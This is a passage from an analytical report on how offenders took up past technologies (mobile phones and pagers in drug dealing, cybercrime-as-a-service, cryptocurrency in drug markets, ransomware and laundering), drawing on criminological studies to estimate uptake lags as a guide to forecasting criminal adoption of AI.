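
The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β then shows whether homicide fell further in counties where masts went up faster.

In urban counties in the 1990s, β was −0.154 and mast density rose by 9.4. Together, these figures imply 1.45 fewer homicides per 100,000 people, or about 2,900 fewer a year in a population of 200 million. Homicides nationwide fell by about 9,900 between 1990 and 2000, so phones would account for 29 per cent of the fall. Edlund and Machado's lower estimate of 1,900, or 19 per cent, matches the smaller coefficient they found for urban counties over all four decades.

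Several of their checks matched the theory's predictions. Masts had no detectable effect in rural counties, or in the 1970s, before mobile service was available. The link was stronger for killings related to drugs and gangs than for miscellaneous ones such as hunting accidents, and there was no link for killings of wives.

The figure of 19 to 29 per cent is a range between two central estimates, so it greatly understates the uncertainty. The standard error of the urban coefficient (0.063) implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 6 to 53 per cent. The timing is also unclear. Across all counties, the coefficient for the 1980s was −0.139, almost the same as the −0.151 for the 1990s, although few street dealers could have afforded a mobile phone in the 1980s. The 1980s estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, so it doesn't refute the theory, but the data don't clearly show that the effect was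 specific to the 1990s. Edlund and Machado were surprised to find an effect on killings of girlfriends and close relatives as well. They suggested afterwards that less profitable gangs meant fewer guns in dealers' homes.

Alex Piquero, a criminologist, told The Washington Times (2019) that Edlund and Machado's study lacked local context, such as interviews with people who had dealt drugs in the 1990s. Piquero had worked on an earlier study of national figures that linked mobile phones to a fall in property crime but not in violent crime. Edlund and Machado reply that national figures cannot be used to compare places that got good service early with places that got it late. But Piquero's point about interviews still stands, because a mast shows only that a dealer could have made a call.

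Interviews might also settle whether pagers had already reduced street-corner dealing before mobile phones did. Berry writes that it began to decline once dealers had pagers. Edlund and Machado think pagers mainly changed how dealers contacted their suppliers, but the only support they cite is an answer on the website Quora.

The fall in killings has other possible explanations. *Dial 911 for Murder* attributes much of it to quicker emergency response, which saved people who would otherwise have died of their wounds. Mobile phones could have contributed to that by letting witnesses call for help sooner, although this would not explain why gang killings fell the most. According to The Appeal's *Economists say more guns and less regulation caused the crime spike*, two economists blame the earlier rise in killings on a large supply of cheap pistols. If they are right, some of the later fall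 may have had little to do with phones. Edlund and Machado's work makes it plausible that phones prevented some killings, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on the size of their estimate.

### What a forecaster can take from each case

| Case | Uptake lag | Growth and peak | Defenders' response | Side effects | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone cloning | About 8 years (service from 1983, rapid growth from 1991) | Losses peaked in 1995–96 | PINs worked for months; later technology nearly ended it by 2000 | Anonymous phones for drug dealers | Date of the first clone; numbers of cloners and clones |
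| Payphone toll fraud | Unknown | Well known by 1987; revenue peaked in November 1990 | First block failed; gates and then software ended it by June 1992 | Attracted other criminals to the terminal | Start date; number of hustlers; total losses |
| Pagers in drug dealing | At most 8 or 9 years (city-wide pagers from 1980) | Common by the late 1980s; no measured peak | Surcharges, bans for minors, limits on payphones | Dealers less tied to one place | Share of dealers who used them |
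| Mobile phones in drug dealing | Under 10 years for large traffickers, over 10 for street dealers | No measured peak | Wiretaps, later phone forensics | Possibly fewer homicides and cheaper drugs | Share of dealers who used them |

The lags depend heavily on the starting date used. In 1997 the New York Times reported that drug dealing had moved indoors. That report came 14 years after the first mobile phone went on sale, but three years after prepaid service began. For offenders with little money, it is probably better to count from when a technology became cheap and easy to obtain. Large traffickers could afford phones from the beginning, so the launch date makes more sense for them.

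The lags of about eight years are also more likely to be too long than too short, because they end when police or companies noticed widespread use, which may have been well after it began. The four rows are not independent cases, because they all come mainly from the US in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cloned phones in the first row are some of the mobile phones in the last.

The speed of adoption is harder to estimate than the lag. The Secret Service said its arrests for phone fraud had doubled every year since 1991, which would be a 32-fold increase in five years, but arrests also rise when police try harder. Losses are a better guide to the peak, though they depend on how much each offender stole and what a call cost, as well as on the number of offenders.

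The record is most informative about defenders. In both cases of stolen calls, offenders got around the first major fix within months, and a lasting fix took longer. At the bus terminal, about 18 months passed between the first block and the final software. Nearly eliminating cloning took three to five years after PINs first succeeded, because companies had to replace equipment across the country.

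None of these sources gives an upper limit for uptake. The closest figure is the 4 per cent of revenue that mobile companies lost to fraud at the peak, but this doesn't measure uptake. Converting it into a share of offenders would require knowing how many people were cloning phones and how many others could have done so but never tried.

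## What the record of the internet and automated crime shows

In the 1990s, phone cloners sold cloned phones to people who could not have made their own. Online offenders also built an industry on selling to people who lacked the skills to do the work themselves. Over about 30 years, they went from being hobbyists who did everything themselves to running attack services that anyone could rent for $10 a month. Much of what they sold was automation, so this history is closely relevant to AI.

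### From hobbyists to rented services

*The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) traces hacking to students who experimented with university mainframes in the late 1950s, when nobody considered it illegal. For the next two decades, few people outside large institutions had access to a computer, so offenders tended to be insiders. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015), a survey of research on the criminal economy, cites the example of a head teller at the Union Dime Savings Bank who directed a computer fraud in the early 1970s that cost the bank more than $1 million.

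Home computers and modems let outsiders in during the 1980s. The first widespread viruses appeared early in the decade, and the first worms that spread across networks near its end. Hobbyists swapped advice and programs on bulletin boards, which were computers that other people could dial into by phone. Even then they disliked repetitive work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1989 study which found that the programs on these boards mostly automated the duller parts of breaking into computers and phone networks.

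A program lets people use skills they don't have. As hackers moved from bulletin boards to chat channels and then to web forums, researchers began to describe a few people who find weaknesses in software, a somewhat larger group who build tools to exploit them, and a much larger group of novices who run the tools. Hackers mockingly call these novices "script kiddies".

In *Understanding the Impact of Hacker Innovation upon IS Security Countermeasures*, Zadig (2016) used Rogers's ideas to study how tools and techniques spread through four hacker communities. The factors that mattered most were whether a tool met the community's needs, how complex it was, and whether using it improved a member's image. The most influential members included senior members, members who wrote tutorials, and whoever had introduced the tool. A good tutorial makes an existing tool easier to use, so a forecaster who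 watches only for better tools may miss when novices become able to use an old one.

Early signs of online crime for profit appeared in the 1990s, and it took off around 2000. Lusthaus attributes this to companies doing more business online. Thomas and colleagues add that online shopping and advertising made every connected computer valuable to criminals, who could use it to send junk email, fake clicks on adverts or search for card numbers. Marketplaces such as CarderPlanet, which opened in 2001, attracted hundreds and sometimes thousands of members.

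Cybercriminals had difficulty selling to strangers, and better hacking tools could not have solved the problem. Buyers and sellers used false names, many were professional swindlers, and nobody could go to court over a bad deal. Lusthaus interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries, partly to find out how criminals dealt with this. He gives most weight to reputation and enforcement. On some forums, trusted reviewers checked new products before other members bought them, and forums expelled known cheats.

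The last step was to rent tools out instead of selling them. Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, went on sale in 2007 for several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers still had to adapt it to particular banks and get it onto victims' computers. In 2011 its source code leaked, which destroyed the market for copies. Members of the Zeus community then began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program, which opened it to customers with very little skill.

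By the early 2010s, cybercrime-as-a-service covered nearly every step of a crime script. Thomas and colleagues describe a spammer who sells replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a supplier, who pays other people to disguise where the accounts come from and to pass the website's checks. Others supply the web address, the hosting, the card processing and the handbags. A scam that once needed one person who could do everything might now involve a dozen specialists.

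The uptake lag depends heavily on the starting point, as it did with phones. Cybercrime-as-a-service matured about 30 years after home computers arrived but only about 15 years after the web opened to commerce in the mid-1990s, and Zeus went from product to service in about four years. The four-year lag is probably the best guide to how quickly criminals will take up a new tool, because sellers of criminal AI services today, like the people who rented out Zeus, already have forums, customers and ways of moving money.

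### An old fraud in new media

Criminologists have long disagreed about whether online crime is new. Peter Grabosky argued that most of it is familiar crime in a new medium, while David Wall thought the internet had made much of it novel. According to Lusthaus, the field has gradually come to accept Grabosky's broader approach.

Advance-fee fraud supports Grabosky. The victim pays a fee to release a much larger sum, which doesn't exist. In the nineteenth century, swindlers posted letters on behalf of a rich man who was supposedly in a Spanish prison. In the 1980s, fraudsters in Nigeria and elsewhere posted letters from supposed officials who needed help to move money abroad. They took up fax machines as offices bought them, and by the late 1990s they had moved to email, only a few years after ordinary people began to use it. The fraudsters already had a story that worked and a way to collect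 the money, so they only had to change how they reached victims.

Email made contacting potential victims almost free, but it did not make the rest of the fraud any quicker. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster has $500 to spend and can keep up 20 conversations at once. Letters at 50 cents each reach 1,000 people, and if one in 200 replies, the fraudster has five conversations. The same $500 spent on email reaches a million people. Even if only one in 10,000 replies, 100 people write back, and the fraudster has time for 20 of them. Contacting a thousand times as many people therefore produces only four times as many conversations.

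In this example, the bottleneck has moved from postage to writing replies. To grow further, a fraudster has to hire people to write them or find a machine that can. Forecasters who measured criminals' uptake of email by counting scam messages would have greatly overestimated the growth in victims.

### What the automated tools did

Most of the automation that offenders bought before AI did one narrow job many times over. Spammers sent junk email in bulk through botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one person controls. Phishing kits are ready-made imitations of a bank's or company's website that collect the passwords people type into them. Exploit kits are software packages that infect the computers of people who visit a website. Booters are services that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a gamer's internet connection with traffic until it stops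 working.

Thomas and colleagues collected prices for many of these services from earlier studies. One of those studies concerns CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is a person.

| Service | Price | What the buyer no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 infected computers in the US or UK | $100–180 | A way to infect them |
| 1,000 infected computers outside the US, UK and Europe | Under $10 | The same |
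| Exploit kit (Blackhole or Nuclear) | $1,500 a year | Knowledge of flaws in web browsers |
| 1,000 Twitter accounts | $1–20 | Time to register them |
| 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 | Time to solve them, or software that could |
| Denial-of-service attacks | From $10 a month | A botnet |

These are advertised prices, so they show supply. Thomas and colleagues say nobody knew how widely criminals bought such services. They cite one of the few measures of actual use, a study which found that at least 60 per cent of the most prevalent malware families in 2011 had spread through the trade in infected computers. That figure doesn't measure how many offenders were buying.

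In the spam trade, automation expanded the advertising but not the rest of the business. One research team tracked spam campaigns for more than three months and collected 346 million links. The links led to 54,000 web domains, which displayed only 968 different page designs, and behind those were 30 sales organisations. These organisations could take on hundreds or thousands of spammers because they paid only a commission on each sale, and most spammers may have sold nothing. Judged by the number of messages, the industry was enormous, but only a few dozen firms could take a card payment and deliver the goods.

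Phishing also looks modest when researchers count victims instead of messages. In another study that Thomas and colleagues cite, a fake banking site caught about 30 people on average before it disappeared. A phishing kit makes it easy to put up another site, but the criminal still has to get money out of the stolen accounts.

The best evidence on what happens when police intervene comes from booters. The FBI took down 15 of them in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter soon returned at a new web address.

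Police in several countries began a much larger operation in December 2022, in which they seized booter websites in two waves and set up some fake ones. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), the first wave cut the worldwide volume of denial-of-service attacks by 20 to 40 per cent and the second had little effect. The overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. Yet the booters that came back under similar names lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors.

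These results are consistent if customers who lost their usual booter went to another one. Seizures can ruin a particular business without doing lasting damage to the trade. Phone companies had more lasting success against cloning because they changed the equipment that made it possible, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for the whole internet.

### Why some online crimes grow and others stall

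*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs to examine why one kind of crime becomes an industry while another stays small, a difference that prices and takedowns do not explain. Its framework has six stages: the preconditions that make a crime possible, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, the reasons defenders are weak, and the saturation that eventually stops growth.

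A post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper points out that finance is one big difference between criminal and lawful business. A malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. The post compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A reader replied that most businesses used to start that way, and that rented servers have made it much cheaper to start again after a seizure. Both points can be true, because lack of capital matters most for crimes that need a large investment before they earn anything, and renting reduces that investment.

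The framework can be tried on two services in the price list. Booters scaled, but CAPTCHA-solving software stalled even though spammers badly needed CAPTCHAs solved.

| Stage | Booters | CAPTCHA-solving software |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Online games with opponents to knock offline; botnets with spare capacity | Websites that guard registration with puzzles; spammers who need thousands of accounts |
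| Barriers to entry | For customers, about $10 a month; for operators, someone who can manage servers | Writing a program that can read distorted text and sounds |
| Pathways to scale | Large booters resell capacity to small ones | Copies of a program cost almost nothing |
| Bottlenecks | Few competent people want to manage the servers | Somebody must rewrite the program when the puzzles change |
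| Defenders | Weak: seizures reduce attacks for weeks | Strong: a website can change its puzzles whenever it likes |
| Saturation | Probably the number of people who want to disrupt a game or website | Human solvers who charge $1 per thousand |

Denial-of-service attacks first became well known as a form of protest, with many people taking part from their own computers. Small groups then built botnets to attack without a crowd. According to Collier and colleagues, the mass market came from online gaming, where some players wanted to disconnect their opponents but lacked the skill or the nerve to run a botnet. Once they could order and pay for an attack through a website, they needed no technical knowledge. A forecaster who studied only hackers would probably have missed this growth in demand.

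Offenders came to favour human workers over software for solving CAPTCHAs because people were cheaper. One software seller advertised an accuracy of 25 to 30 per cent on Hotmail's puzzles and 48 to 50 per cent on Yahoo's. A rival service that sent the puzzles to human workers advertised more than 98 per cent, for as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. The workers lived in countries such as India, China and Vietnam, and some of the most active earned less than $50 a month. Researchers who studied this market concluded that keeping the software up to date cost more than paying people.

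So automated CAPTCHA solving stalled while CAPTCHA solving as a whole grew. Whether spammers would automate the work was a separate question from whether CAPTCHAs would stop them, and the answer to both was largely no. The result also depended on human solvers being cheaper than software that had to be rewritten for each new puzzle, which could change. Software that didn't need rewriting would have eliminated their price advantage.

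Anderson and colleagues present the framework as a possible way to predict which new crimes will grow. It is easier to use with hindsight, because an analyst who knows that booters succeeded is likely to describe their defenders as weak. The framework also has no timescale or weights, so it can't be used to estimate how long criminals will take to adopt a tool. Forecasters can use it to look for the stage at which a crime is most likely to stop, which a demonstration of a new tool doesn't show.

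### The dull work behind cybercrime

The shortage of people to manage booters' servers is part of a more general pattern. Collier and colleagues carried out 11 interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from forums and chat channels. They found that most of the work was boring. Their interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance and support, such as renting servers, moving them when a hosting company removed them, and helping customers who couldn't pay or didn't understand the website.

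Forums depend on similar work by moderators, who read posts, remove spam and ban troublemakers, often for about $20 a month and sometimes for nothing. When they stop, the forum fills with junk and its users leave.

This work earns little respect among hackers because people notice it only when it goes wrong. It suits some workers at first. One told the interviewers that the job could be done while smoking cannabis, and others fitted it around school or video games. But there was little to learn and no way to advance. Another had run a booter for almost a year before they "lost all motivation" and left. A booter that loses its server manager can soon lose its reputation and customers, so some services close because their workers get bored, without any police action.

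Eleven interviews with people recruited through booters' own websites and chat channels can't show how cybercriminals in general spend their time, and nobody logged the hours. Booters are also at the cheap end of the trade. Still, Lusthaus describes criminal businesses with managers, accounting and marketing, and Collier and colleagues mention that even ransomware gangs do a lot of customer support, since victims need help to pay. Businesses like these very likely need routine office work.

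If most of the work is maintenance and support, the most impressive automation may save the least time. Suppose a booter team works 100 hours a week. Programming, the job that the AI coding tools studied by Hughes and colleagues speed up, takes 10 of those hours, and maintenance and support take the other 90. A tool that makes programming ten times faster saves nine hours. A much less impressive tool that halves the time spent on maintenance and support saves 45. In general:

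share of time saved = share of time spent on the task × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

With these invented figures, even a tool that made programming instantaneous could save at most 10 per cent of the team's time. The formula leaves out bottlenecks. If the team can't grow because it has only one competent server manager, an hour of that person's time is worth far more than an hour of anyone else's. But in Collier and colleagues' account the bottleneck is maintenance work, so both calculations point to the same tasks.

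Many groups did not automate these tasks earlier because, according to Collier and colleagues, they lacked the technical skill to fit automation into their work, even when they could buy the technology. Another obstacle was that hosting companies, payment firms and chat services kept closing their accounts, and each closure needed a slightly different response. Low pay must have mattered as well, because a program that replaces a moderator has to cost less than $20 a month to be worth buying.

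The low pay also suggests that cheaper labour would not be the main gain from better automation. Making services last longer could matter more. The people who answer customers and move servers get bored after a year, which has limited growth without any effort by the police. Automating their work would weaken that limit.

### Whether easier tools brought a flood of offenders

People who worry about easier criminal tools usually expect them to bring in many new offenders. The internet is a good test of this because criminal tools became easier to use and buy for 20 years. The results differ for the number of offenders, their skill and their earnings.

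van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tested part of the claim with data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. Most of the listings on these markets were for drugs and other goods, but the sites also sold tools and services for cybercrime. If criminals could now buy every step of a crime ready-made, sales of those steps should have grown quickly.

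The researchers based their predictions on an economic theory about when businesses make something themselves and when they buy it. The main variable, which they call *k*, is how specific a product is to one seller or buyer. When *k* is zero, one seller's product is as good as another's, and strangers can trade it anonymously. Stolen card numbers come close to this. Products with a higher *k* include malware written for a particular target. As *k* rises, each side has more to lose if the other lets it down, so the trade moves to invitation-only forums or offenders do the work themselves.

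Judging by buyers' feedback, which gives a rough count of sales, the markets sold at least $15 million worth of cybercrime products in six years. A little over $8 million came from sales to other criminals, including about $2 million in 2016, and nearly $7 million came from retail products such as a few stolen Netflix accounts. The markets had offers for most steps of the crime scripts, but often with little choice and few sales. Cash-out services, which turn stolen data or balances into usable money, had the most listings and the highest revenue.

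Van Wegberg and colleagues found some growth but no boom, and concluded that criminals still could not outsource certain critical steps. Van Wegberg told Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, that fears about lower barriers to entry had not come true. Most sellers were experienced professionals who had refund policies and offered customer support.

This is good evidence against a flood on these eight markets, but weaker evidence about cybercrime as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that services that charge a subscription or pay commission often sell better elsewhere. Booters, which mostly take orders on their own websites, are the clearest case of novices arriving in large numbers. The 2022 seizures support this. If closing a set of booters cut worldwide attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, even briefly, their customers must have been responsible for a substantial share of all attacks.

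Figures for crime as a whole are harder to interpret. Collier and Hutchings note in *Cybercrime* that the recorded crime rate in England and Wales doubled when the national crime survey first included fraud and computer misuse in 2016. They take this as a sign that crime had been moving online instead of falling. The survey shows that earlier figures had missed a great deal of crime, but not how fast that crime had grown, because nobody had asked about it before. It also doesn't show how many offenders there were, since one fraudster can reach thousands of people.

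Few of the new offenders seem to have been burglars who moved online. Collier and Hutchings cite research that online offenders tend to differ from other offenders, and Anderson and colleagues say that people who phish for bank details have different backgrounds and skills from people who break into houses. For booters, the number of possible users was closer to the number of angry gamers than to the number of existing criminals. Forecasters should therefore be careful about estimating the possible users of a new tool by counting existing criminals.

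The average skill of online offenders fell. Collier and Hutchings write that most online crime is now petty fraud, harassment or the reuse of old tricks in easy-to-use tools. News reports give a different impression because they call almost every attack sophisticated. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) explain that various people have an incentive to exaggerate. For instance, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was highly skilled.

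Skill still mattered, though. According to Collier and colleagues, someone buying an exploit kit had to find an honest seller on a forum full of cheats, make the kit work and get the money out. Only services that took over the whole job removed these obstacles. Lusthaus notes that some methods of getting the money out need almost no technical ability, but they do need people who are willing to take the risk and often to turn up in person.

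Earnings were low for most people. The average worker made "pocket change", Collier wrote in a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Secret Weakness of Cyber-Criminals*. Van Wegberg and colleagues' data allow a rough check. The eight markets had about 6,250 seller accounts for digital and miscellaneous goods, which together took in about $29 million, or roughly $4,700 per account, before costs, over the whole time each market was observed. The figure includes some goods unrelated to cybercrime. It also understates earnings for sellers who had accounts on several markets or whose buyers left no feedback.

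An average like this hides large differences. Thomas and colleagues, who had no better source, cite news reports that a single major theft of card data could bring in $70 million to $300 million. Easier tools seem to have added many offenders who earn little.

Low earnings and dull work affect the number of offenders because they determine how long people stay. If arrivals are steady, then:

active offenders = new offenders per month × average months each one stays

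Suppose 100 people a month start using a criminal service and each stays for a year, which gives 1,200 active users at any time. If an easier version attracts 200 people a month but they leave after six months, there are still 1,200 active users, although uptake measured by new accounts would have doubled. The booter operators' boredom and the customers' small profits suggest that many people left quickly, but none of these studies measured how quickly.

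## What the cryptocurrency record shows

By the early 2010s online offenders could buy most steps of a crime ready-made, but they still struggled to get paid safely. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, eased part of this problem by letting people pay strangers in other countries without a bank that could check identities or reverse the payment. Its public ledger begins on 3 January 2009, and from then on anyone with a computer and an internet connection could use it. Offenders adopted it much faster for some crimes than for others.

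| Criminal use | Evidence | Time since Bitcoin's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Online drug markets | Silk Road opened in January 2011 | 2 years |
| Ransomware | CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 | Under 5 years |
| Laundering by online bank thieves | Dutch police cases that researchers selected in 2014–15 | At most 7 years |
| Large investment scams | BitConnect took about $2 billion before it collapsed in January 2018 | About 8 years |
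| Laundering by organised crime in general | Absent from the same Dutch cases, well established in the EU by 2026 | Probably more than 5 years, at most 17 |

These lags would look different if they ended at the first attempt. A Texan was running a bitcoin Ponzi scheme in 2011, so investment scams would have the same lag as drug markets. But scams on the scale of BitConnect needed many people who had heard of cryptocurrency and hoped to get rich from it, and it took several more years for there to be enough of them.

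### Online drug markets

Silk Road worked much like eBay. *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) describes the usual steps on such markets. The buyer gets bitcoin from an exchange, a business that swaps it for ordinary money, and deposits it with the market. The market holds the payment until the seller has posted the drugs, often in a vacuum-sealed bag with a false return address. The buyer then leaves feedback, which gives strangers some reason to trust the seller.

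The markets needed both Bitcoin and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website and where the site is hosted. Tor grew out of work by the US Navy and had been open to the public for years before Bitcoin existed. Silk Road's founder combined Tor and Bitcoin within about two years of Bitcoin's launch.

Offenders adopted cryptocurrency unusually early, whereas they mostly followed the general public in using phones and email. Foley and colleagues estimate that illegal use of Bitcoin began to grow strongly three or four years before legal use did. A drug dealer selling by post had no good alternative to Bitcoin, while few shoppers had a reason to switch from bank cards.

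The FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, and other markets soon replaced it, much as new booters replaced the ones that police seized. AlphaBay, one of the largest, had more than 350,000 items for sale by 2017.

Offenders who already used one cryptocurrency may have found it easy to switch to another. In August 2016, AlphaBay began to accept Monero, which hides more about each payment than Bitcoin does. Foley and colleagues compared illegal and legal Bitcoin activity in the eight weeks before and after. They estimate that illegal users made about 90,000 fewer Bitcoin transactions a day after the change, a fall of some 40 per cent from 217,000. They also cite a market operator's estimate, reported in January 2017, that 98 per cent of transactions were still in bitcoin, which is hard to reconcile with so large a fall. Other markets may have accepted Monero at about the same time, and some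 users may have gone back to Bitcoin, so the estimated fall is weak evidence for a lasting switch.

Many dark web sellers took up cryptocurrency without learning to use it safely. *Risky Business* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021) examined the records of 1,733 sellers on Hansa, a market that operated from 2015 to 2017. It covered passwords, encryption and how easily investigators could trace sellers' cash-outs, and found poor security among every type of seller. Those who sold digital goods, such as stolen card numbers, were more careless than those who sold drugs, possibly because they thought they were less likely to be caught. A forecaster who assumes that offenders will wait until they have mastered a tool would probably predict uptake too late.

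### Ransomware and the missing payment method

In December 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post that supposedly contained information about AIDS. After about 90 restarts, a program from the disk scrambled the names of the computer's files and demanded $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. The scheme had the main elements of modern ransomware, but it failed and few criminals copied it.

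The scheme had two obvious weaknesses. The program locked and unlocked the files with the same key, so specialists could work out the key and help victims recover their files for free. Victims also had to post a banker's draft or money order to an address that police could watch.

Ransomware criminals had effective encryption well before they had a good way to collect money from thousands of strangers. By 2006 some were using public-key encryption, in which the key that locks the files can't unlock them. But a bank can reverse a card payment, and police can trace a bank transfer to an account holder. A bitcoin payment is final, crosses borders, and appears on a public ledger where the extortionist can check that it has arrived.

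CryptoLocker was the first widely successful ransomware to take payment in Bitcoin. It appeared 24 years after the first known ransomware, which was distributed on floppy disks, but less than five years after Bitcoin. It could also reach victims through an existing botnet, which ran on a descendant of the bank-theft program Zeus.

Cryptocurrency was probably not essential to CryptoLocker's early success. Its victims could also pay with prepaid vouchers, and earlier gangs had made money from vouchers alone by locking people's screens and posing as the police. But a voucher held a few hundred dollars at most, so vouchers were useless for demanding a million dollars from a hospital or manufacturer. The case that ransomware needed cryptocurrency is therefore much stronger for its later growth than for its early success.

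Biedron (2024), in *Cybercrime in the Digital Age*, cites a press report that ransom payments passed $1 billion in 2023, a record. *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026), a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, states that ransomware victims always pay in cryptocurrency. It also describes how the business has expanded since CryptoLocker, with a small core group writing the ransomware and renting it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The two sides typically split each ransom 80–20.

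A forecast based on encryption alone would have gone badly wrong. Suppose someone in 1990 had treated the floppy disk as the start of a new crime and applied the lag of about eight years from phone cloning. They would have expected routine ransomware by 1997, some 16 years too early. Someone who studied only Bitcoin in 2009 could have made the opposite mistake, because a new way to pay gives little hint that extortion is about to become profitable. A better rule is:

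date of routine use = date when the last necessary part becomes available + time offenders take to combine the parts

For CryptoLocker, the second term was at most four years and eight months, counting from Bitcoin's launch. It was shorter if the last necessary part was an exchange where ordinary victims could buy bitcoin.

The rule, like the six-stage framework of Anderson and colleagues, is easier to use with hindsight. A forecaster can reduce this problem by writing out the crime script in advance and noting the step at which early attempts fail. A forecaster who did this in 1990 would have identified payment as that step, but could not have given a date, because nobody knew when a suitable payment system would exist.

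### Why traditional organised crime kept to cash

The best evidence on offenders who could have used cryptocurrency but apparently did not comes from the Dutch Organised Crime Monitor, a long-running research project that analyses closed police investigations. *Money talks* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) used the project's latest 30 cases to study how offenders spent and hid their money. The police files included wiretaps, interrogations, seized accounts and the results of undercover work.

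Twenty-three of the cases were traditional organised crime, including 13 of offline drug trafficking. Kruisbergen and colleagues found no cryptocurrency in any of the 23, and prepaid cards in only one. The other seven cases depended on information technology, and four of them involved bitcoin: an online drug market, a service that exchanged bitcoin for cash, and two gangs that used malware to steal from online bank accounts.

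Kruisbergen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the traditional groups did not use it:

- They may not have known about the new options.
- They may have been put off by the risk of theft, the unstable exchange rate, the limits of Bitcoin's anonymity, and the few places where they could spend it.
- Their existing methods worked, so they had no need to change.
- They may have used it without the police noticing.

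These reasons are the researchers' conjectures, since the files record what offenders did with their money but rarely why. The third reason has the most support from the rest of the study. One drug trafficker spent more than €20,000 in cash on a Mercedes and another €20,000 on rent, and a contact paid nearly €9,000 in cash for a holiday. Traffickers have little reason to find an alternative to cash when sellers accept that much of it without asking questions.

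The form in which offenders received their money probably mattered too. Street drug sales bring in banknotes, online drug sales bring in bitcoin, and bank malware brings in digital euros. Even the online offenders eventually wanted cash. Some met exchangers in burger and coffee chains with Wi-Fi and exchanged bitcoin for banknotes, for a commission of about 7 per cent.

A study that Kruisbergen and colleagues cite found that smuggling cash cost cocaine traders 10 to 17 per cent of the sum they moved. At 7 per cent per exchange, a trafficker who turned cash into bitcoin, sent it abroad and had it turned back into cash would keep 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86.5 per cent, so the transfer would cost about 13.5 per cent. They might get a better rate on the first exchange, because the exchangers constantly needed cash. Still, any saving is too small and uncertain to explain why a trafficker would abandon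 a trusted courier.

The Dutch cases are older than the study's publication date suggests. The monitor's researchers chose them in 2014 and 2015, when Bitcoin was only five or six years old, and the investigations had already closed. The sample of 23 is also small. If 12 per cent of all such groups had used cryptocurrency, a random sample of that size would still contain no users about one time in 20. The sample wasn't random either, since it depended on which groups the police pursued and how much information the files contained. So the study is good evidence that use was uncommon among traditional groups in those years, but it can't show that they would never adopt cryptocurrency.

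### How organised crime's use had changed by 2026

Europol's report covers 731 criminal networks that police forces in the EU and partner countries consider the most threatening. It concludes that cryptocurrency has spread beyond cybercrime and is now a well-established way to hide money across serious and organised crime.

The report gives percentages for older methods, such as the 85 per cent of networks that use legal businesses, but not for cryptocurrency. The countries that supplied the data also chose the networks by their own criteria. The change from no users among 23 Dutch cases to "well-established" therefore doesn't give a growth rate. Property and cash-heavy businesses remain the sectors that offenders exploit most for laundering.

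Offenders' use of cryptocurrency still seems to depend on the form of their proceeds. Europol reports that networks behind online fraud use cryptocurrency widely, alongside bank transfers and property. Networks that trick elderly people into handing over valuables mostly collect jewellery and cash, which they launder in traditional ways.

Some traditional groups now get access to cryptocurrency by hiring specialists. Of the 731 networks, 19 only launder money for others. One network in Europol's report, led by two Ukrainian brothers, provided cash couriers and underground banking to groups involved in drug trafficking, tax evasion and smuggling. It increasingly moved from cash to cryptocurrency to avoid detection. Its customers could benefit from the change without owning cryptocurrency.

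The specialist trade has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis estimated that more than $82 billion was laundered through cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion by Chinese-language networks. These networks' active wallets had increased from a handful a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. One group can store its cryptocurrency in many wallets, so the number of launderers may have grown much less.

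Forecasters need to decide in advance whether hiring a launderer who uses cryptocurrency counts as uptake. Counting it would make an entire drug network a user as soon as its launderer switches to cryptocurrency, but excluding it would miss most of the change in how the network's money moves.

### Why estimates of illegal use conflict

Foley and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of Bitcoin transactions between January 2009 and April 2017 to illegal activity. Companies that trace payments usually report about 1 per cent or less of cryptocurrency volume. People cite both figures when arguing about whether cryptocurrency is mainly for criminals, but the first is a share of the number of Bitcoin transactions, while the second is a share of the value moved across cryptocurrencies.

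Foley and colleagues began with about 6.2 million users whom they could link to crime. Nearly all had sent money to or received money from an online drug market, and the researchers identified the rest from police seizures and market forums. They then used two methods to estimate how many other users were involved in crime.

The first method was based on who traded with whom. It labelled the known users illegal and everyone else legal, then moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the other group into that group, and repeated this until nobody moved. The second used traits that set the known users apart, such as using services that disguise where coins came from, and corrected for detection not being random. The methods put the illegal share of transactions at 45.7 and 46.7 per cent. Foley and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the estimate is sound, but both methods start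 from the same set of known users, so an error in that set could affect both results.

Much of the gap depends on whether one counts the number of payments or their value. Illegal payments tended to be smaller, so their share by value was 23 per cent, half the headline figure.

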